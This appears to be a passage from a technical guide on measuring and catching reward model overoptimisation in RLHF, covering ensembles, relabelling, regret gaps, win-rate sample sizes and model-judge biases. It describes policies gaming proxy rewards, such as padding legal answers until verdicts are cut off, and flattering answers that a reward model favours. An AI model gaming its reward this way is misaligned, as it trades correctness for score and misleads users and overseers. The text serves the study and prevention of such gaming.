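A team can estimate the gap even before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how any score $r'$ would change if a policy were perfectly optimised against $r$ with KL coefficient $\beta$:

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r'\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}-\mathbb{E}[r']$$

Every average is over the starting policy's responses, so the team only has to sample some of them and score them with both reward models. Suppose four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2 on the training reward model and 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 on the held-back one. As $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, the predicted gain in the training score rises from 0.70 to 1.07 to 1.23. The predicted gain in the held-back score rises from 0.15 to 0.17, then falls to 0.13, a sign that 0.25 is too low a value of $\beta$.

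In the paper's experiments, with the same reward model in both roles, the estimate usually stabilized within a thousand samples per prompt. It needs more samples when $\beta$ is small, because a few high-scoring responses then carry nearly all the weight. It also can't account for responses too rare to appear in the sample.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models during training instead of holding one out. The policy's reward can be their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The table shows the reward each rule gives two answers, with the penalty set to half the variance of the scores.

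| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

Answer B wins on average because one reward model scored it far too high. Answer A wins under the two cautious rules. Those rules are meaningful only if the models' scores share a zero point on every prompt, so Eisenstein's team added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

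In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-$n$ up to $n=12{,}500$, gold reward did not fall under either cautious rule, but it did fall under averaging when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% better than a typical single reward model's with clean labels and about 75% better with flipped ones.

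Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after using human preference data. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But all the members failed to detect some of the same faults. Policies tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, those tuned for summary quality wrote too much, and those tuned for factual consistency wrote too little. Simulated labels may partly explain why the two studies differ, because a gold model can share the proxies' biases.

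"Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment" proves that when a policy is tuned on the average of $n$ reward models, its true reward approaches what their long-run average would produce, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If that long-run average is biased, the policy is optimised for the bias. With the variances from the earlier example, 50% of the apparent gain from a single reward model is true gain. Averaging five models raises this to 60%, and averaging more cannot raise it above 62.5%.

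The spread between the ensemble members' scores is a useful warning signal because it grows as the policy's responses become less like the data the reward models were trained on. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's responses as reinforcement learning went on, especially under a weak KL penalty. An error that all members share produces no spread, so this check can't reveal the faults that the ensemble itself misses.

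Running five reward models at every step takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using a single reward model with three output layers, which reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into one reward model by treating each response's features as random quantities. Both designs save compute by basing their reward estimates on mostly the same network, so those estimates probably share more errors than estimates from separate models would.

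### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

A reward model's held-out accuracy goes out of date during training because it was measured on text that the policy no longer writes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on the resulting error, in which the reward model's error on the preference data is multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has moved from that data.

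The remedy is to sample pairs from the current policy, have people label them and measure accuracy again. With 1,000 labelled pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on pairs from three stages of their project. It was 74% accurate on pairs from the earliest models, 70% on pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% on pairs from policies tuned with reinforcement learning.

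When a reward model's accuracy falls on better responses, the main reason may be that those responses are harder to tell apart. To check this, a team can have two people label some of the same pairs. If the labellers' agreement falls as much as the reward model's accuracy, the pairs have become harder to judge. If only the accuracy falls, the reward model probably can't judge these responses reliably.

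The new labels can also train a better reward model. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equal number drawn evenly from the three stages, then tuned a policy against each with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. Because the two datasets were the same size, the benefit came from the mix of stages, not from more data.

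Gao and colleagues estimate that $k$ rounds of retraining add $b\,d\log k$ to the gain in gold reward. In the earlier example of a run to 20 nats, the second round adds 1.2 points, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.5. The formula can't hold for every $k$, because it implies that gains grow without limit as the rounds become shorter and more numerous.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a simulated gold reward and new labels for 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the fine-tuned model each round kept a positive gold reward at that distance. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every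 design.

Two choices made a large difference. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation even with a better reward model.

Gao's calculation assumes that each round continues from the last, which was the less successful option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments weren't a fair test of the formula, because they trained for 6,000 steps in every round, which let the first policy overoptimise badly. Short rounds might have left less damage to undo. The results suggest that a team should collect new labels before quality drops and keep an earlier checkpoint to return to.

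*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. For each prompt, the method treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trains a small part of the reward model on that pair. The reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input. With Llama 3 8B, the method raised the win rate on a standard benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%, and accuracy on a public preference test set from 72.3% to 78.6%.

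These are good results for a training method, but the method doesn't replace checking against fresh labels. If the reward model gives a flattering answer the top score, the update trains the reward model to prefer that answer more strongly. Mean reward also becomes harder to interpret when the reward model changes during the run. Part of the training objective widens the gaps between scores, so a higher reward curve than with a fixed reward model doesn't by itself show that the policy is better.

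### Tracking reward against known answers

When a program or an expert can check which answers are right, a team can plot reward and correctness side by side. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while tuning Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward came from a formula they wrote rather than a learned reward model. It counted an answer's citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for being right. The study is therefore better evidence of how such checks behave than of how often ordinary reward models fail.

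| Training step | Proxy reward | Correct answers on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

All three checkpoints come from the first tenth of the run. With 84 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 17-point fall strongly suggests a real decline but is not conclusive. The decline was beyond doubt by the end of training, when accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%.

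Overall accuracy probably fell because answers were cut off before the verdict. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, but the reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token limit. Answers grew until they hit the limit, and the share with a readable verdict fell from 90% to 11%. The model may also have learned to avoid giving a verdict, which the experiment can't rule out. Among the 35 or so answers that did include a verdict, 66% were correct, against 56% before training. That sample is too small to show an improvement, but a team that saw only the overall accuracy might have concluded that the model had lost legal knowledge.

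Sahoo and Shenk also calculated the correlation between reward and correctness over a moving window of recent responses. It stayed near zero, as expected for a reward that doesn't depend on correctness. With a learned reward model, the correlation should start out positive, and a sustained fall would be the warning. However, correlation doesn't reflect changes in the average, so it stays high if every answer gets worse but the reward model still ranks them correctly.

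Their "regret gap" covers this case by comparing changes in the averages since the start of training:

$$\text{gap}=\Delta(\text{proxy reward})-\alpha\,\Delta(\text{true reward})$$

The constant $\alpha$ converts one scale into the other. The researchers fitted it on the first tenth of the run, assuming that the two rewards moved together during that time. The final gap of about 1.1 correctly indicated trouble, but held-out accuracy was already falling while $\alpha$ was being fitted. A team would do better to set $\alpha$ from an earlier run that people had judged healthy.

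Another of their measures scored how lawyerly an answer looked. It failed as a diagnostic because it used the same three features as the reward, and a diagnostic has to measure something the reward doesn't. By the end, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, whether it was right or wrong.

### Comparing checkpoints with readers

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the equivalent check is to have people compare responses from several checkpoints. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with two checkpoints of a policy at once and choose between their replies at every turn. The policy improved considerably during training, but much less than the reward model had predicted.

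Much of that discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the earlier replies came from the snapshots themselves. When the researchers used the reward model to score those conversations, its predictions came closer to the human results. A team should therefore compare reward and win rate on the same prompts before attributing a gap between them to the reward model.

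The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference matters. To distinguish a true win rate $w$ from 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{(w-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single win-or-lose result at a win rate of 50%.

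| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Labelling time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 245 hours |
| 55% | 784 | 39 hours |
| 60% | 196 | 10 hours |
| 65% | 88 | 4 hours |

With the 2,500 comparisons suggested earlier, a true win rate of 52% is exactly two standard errors above 50%. If two standard errors is the threshold for detecting a difference, the test would miss this one about half the time. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, but ten people judging the same pair give less information than ten people judging different pairs. Ties also reduce the useful sample.

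Testing five checkpoints against the starting policy, each for a 55% win rate, would take 3,920 comparisons, or nearly 200 hours. Even if the policy never changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%, assuming the five tests were independent. It is usually better to choose two or three checkpoints in advance and add another when a quicker check suggests a problem. To find out whether quality has peaked, the team should compare a later checkpoint directly with an earlier one. Comparing their win rates against a common opponent instead would take about twice as many comparisons per checkpoint to detect a five-point difference.

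### Model judges and length

A language model can make these comparisons for a fraction of the price, but its mistakes add noise. If a model judge agrees with people 80% of the time and its errors are random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%. Detecting the difference then takes about 2,200 comparisons instead of 784, which is still affordable with a model judge.

Model judges have several biases that more comparisons can't correct. For example, they can favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picked the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a system whose answers always came first would win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good system. Eisenstein and colleagues guarded against this by presenting each pair in both orders, sampling eight verdicts per order and taking the majority.

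Judges may also favour headings, lists and text like their own, or share errors with the reward model. The same team scored its policies with a larger reward model, but worried that this model had learned the same errors from the same preference data, so the team added a judge not trained on that data. A sensible minimum is to have people label a few hundred of the judge's comparisons, including some from late in training, because a judge that agrees with people about early responses may disagree with them about heavily optimised ones.

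Length needs its own correction. One common approach is to fit a model of the judge's choices in which $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+c\,\Delta)$$

The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(a)$, the model's prediction for answers of equal length. If $a=0.1$ and $c=0.4$, and the new policy's answers are always one unit longer, its raw win rate is 62% and its length-controlled win rate is 52%.

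Huang and colleagues report both rates for Qwen2.5-3B after tuning with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 3,252 | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| RLOO | 3,174 | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| GRPO | 3,012 | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| ReMax | 2,916 | 25.1% | 21.8% |

The four algorithms rank in the same order by raw win rate as by output length, and the one that ranks first comes last once length is controlled. The differences are small enough to be noise, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is best, but it does show how easily a ranking can follow length.

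Length control removes credit for extra length even when the added material is useful, and it doesn't correct for flattery or formatting. A team should report the rates with and without length control and check what the extra words contain.

One check is to read samples of the model's responses. If a fault affects 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. It also helps to read the responses with the highest rewards and those on which two reward models disagree most, since these are likely to include overrated answers. Reading can reveal problems that no metric was designed to find, such as missing verdicts or unwanted advice to see a therapist. It works only if the team acts on what readers notice, which OpenAI failed to do when testers said that its GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

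Some of the people judging factual or technical writing need enough time and expertise to check the claims, because hurried readers may approve persuasive wrong answers.

### Using the three numbers during a run

Held-out loss can still reveal a broken fine-tuning run, but the team shouldn't use it alone to decide when to stop. If the model is going straight to users, the team should also have readers compare a checkpoint near the lowest loss with one or two later ones. If reinforcement learning comes next, pass@k is a better measure to use alongside loss on tasks where a program can mark the answers.

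Held-out preference accuracy can rule out bad reward models before reinforcement learning begins. Once training has changed the policy, the team should measure accuracy again on newly labelled pairs of that policy's outputs, and also measure how often the labellers agree with one another. If accuracy falls without a similar fall in agreement, the team has reason to stop training the policy and retrain the reward model.

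A flat or falling mean reward points to a fault, but a rising one doesn't even show that the code is correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in the TRL library's version of GRPO that produced wrong gradients while the loss fell and the evaluation metrics seemed to improve. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification.

During a run, the best check to use alongside mean reward is a second reward model, with different pretraining and not used in the run's training, that scores the same responses to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint. When the two models' scores diverge, the team should pause and have readers compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one. The team should also schedule at least one such comparison in advance, because an error that both reward models share won't make their scores diverge.
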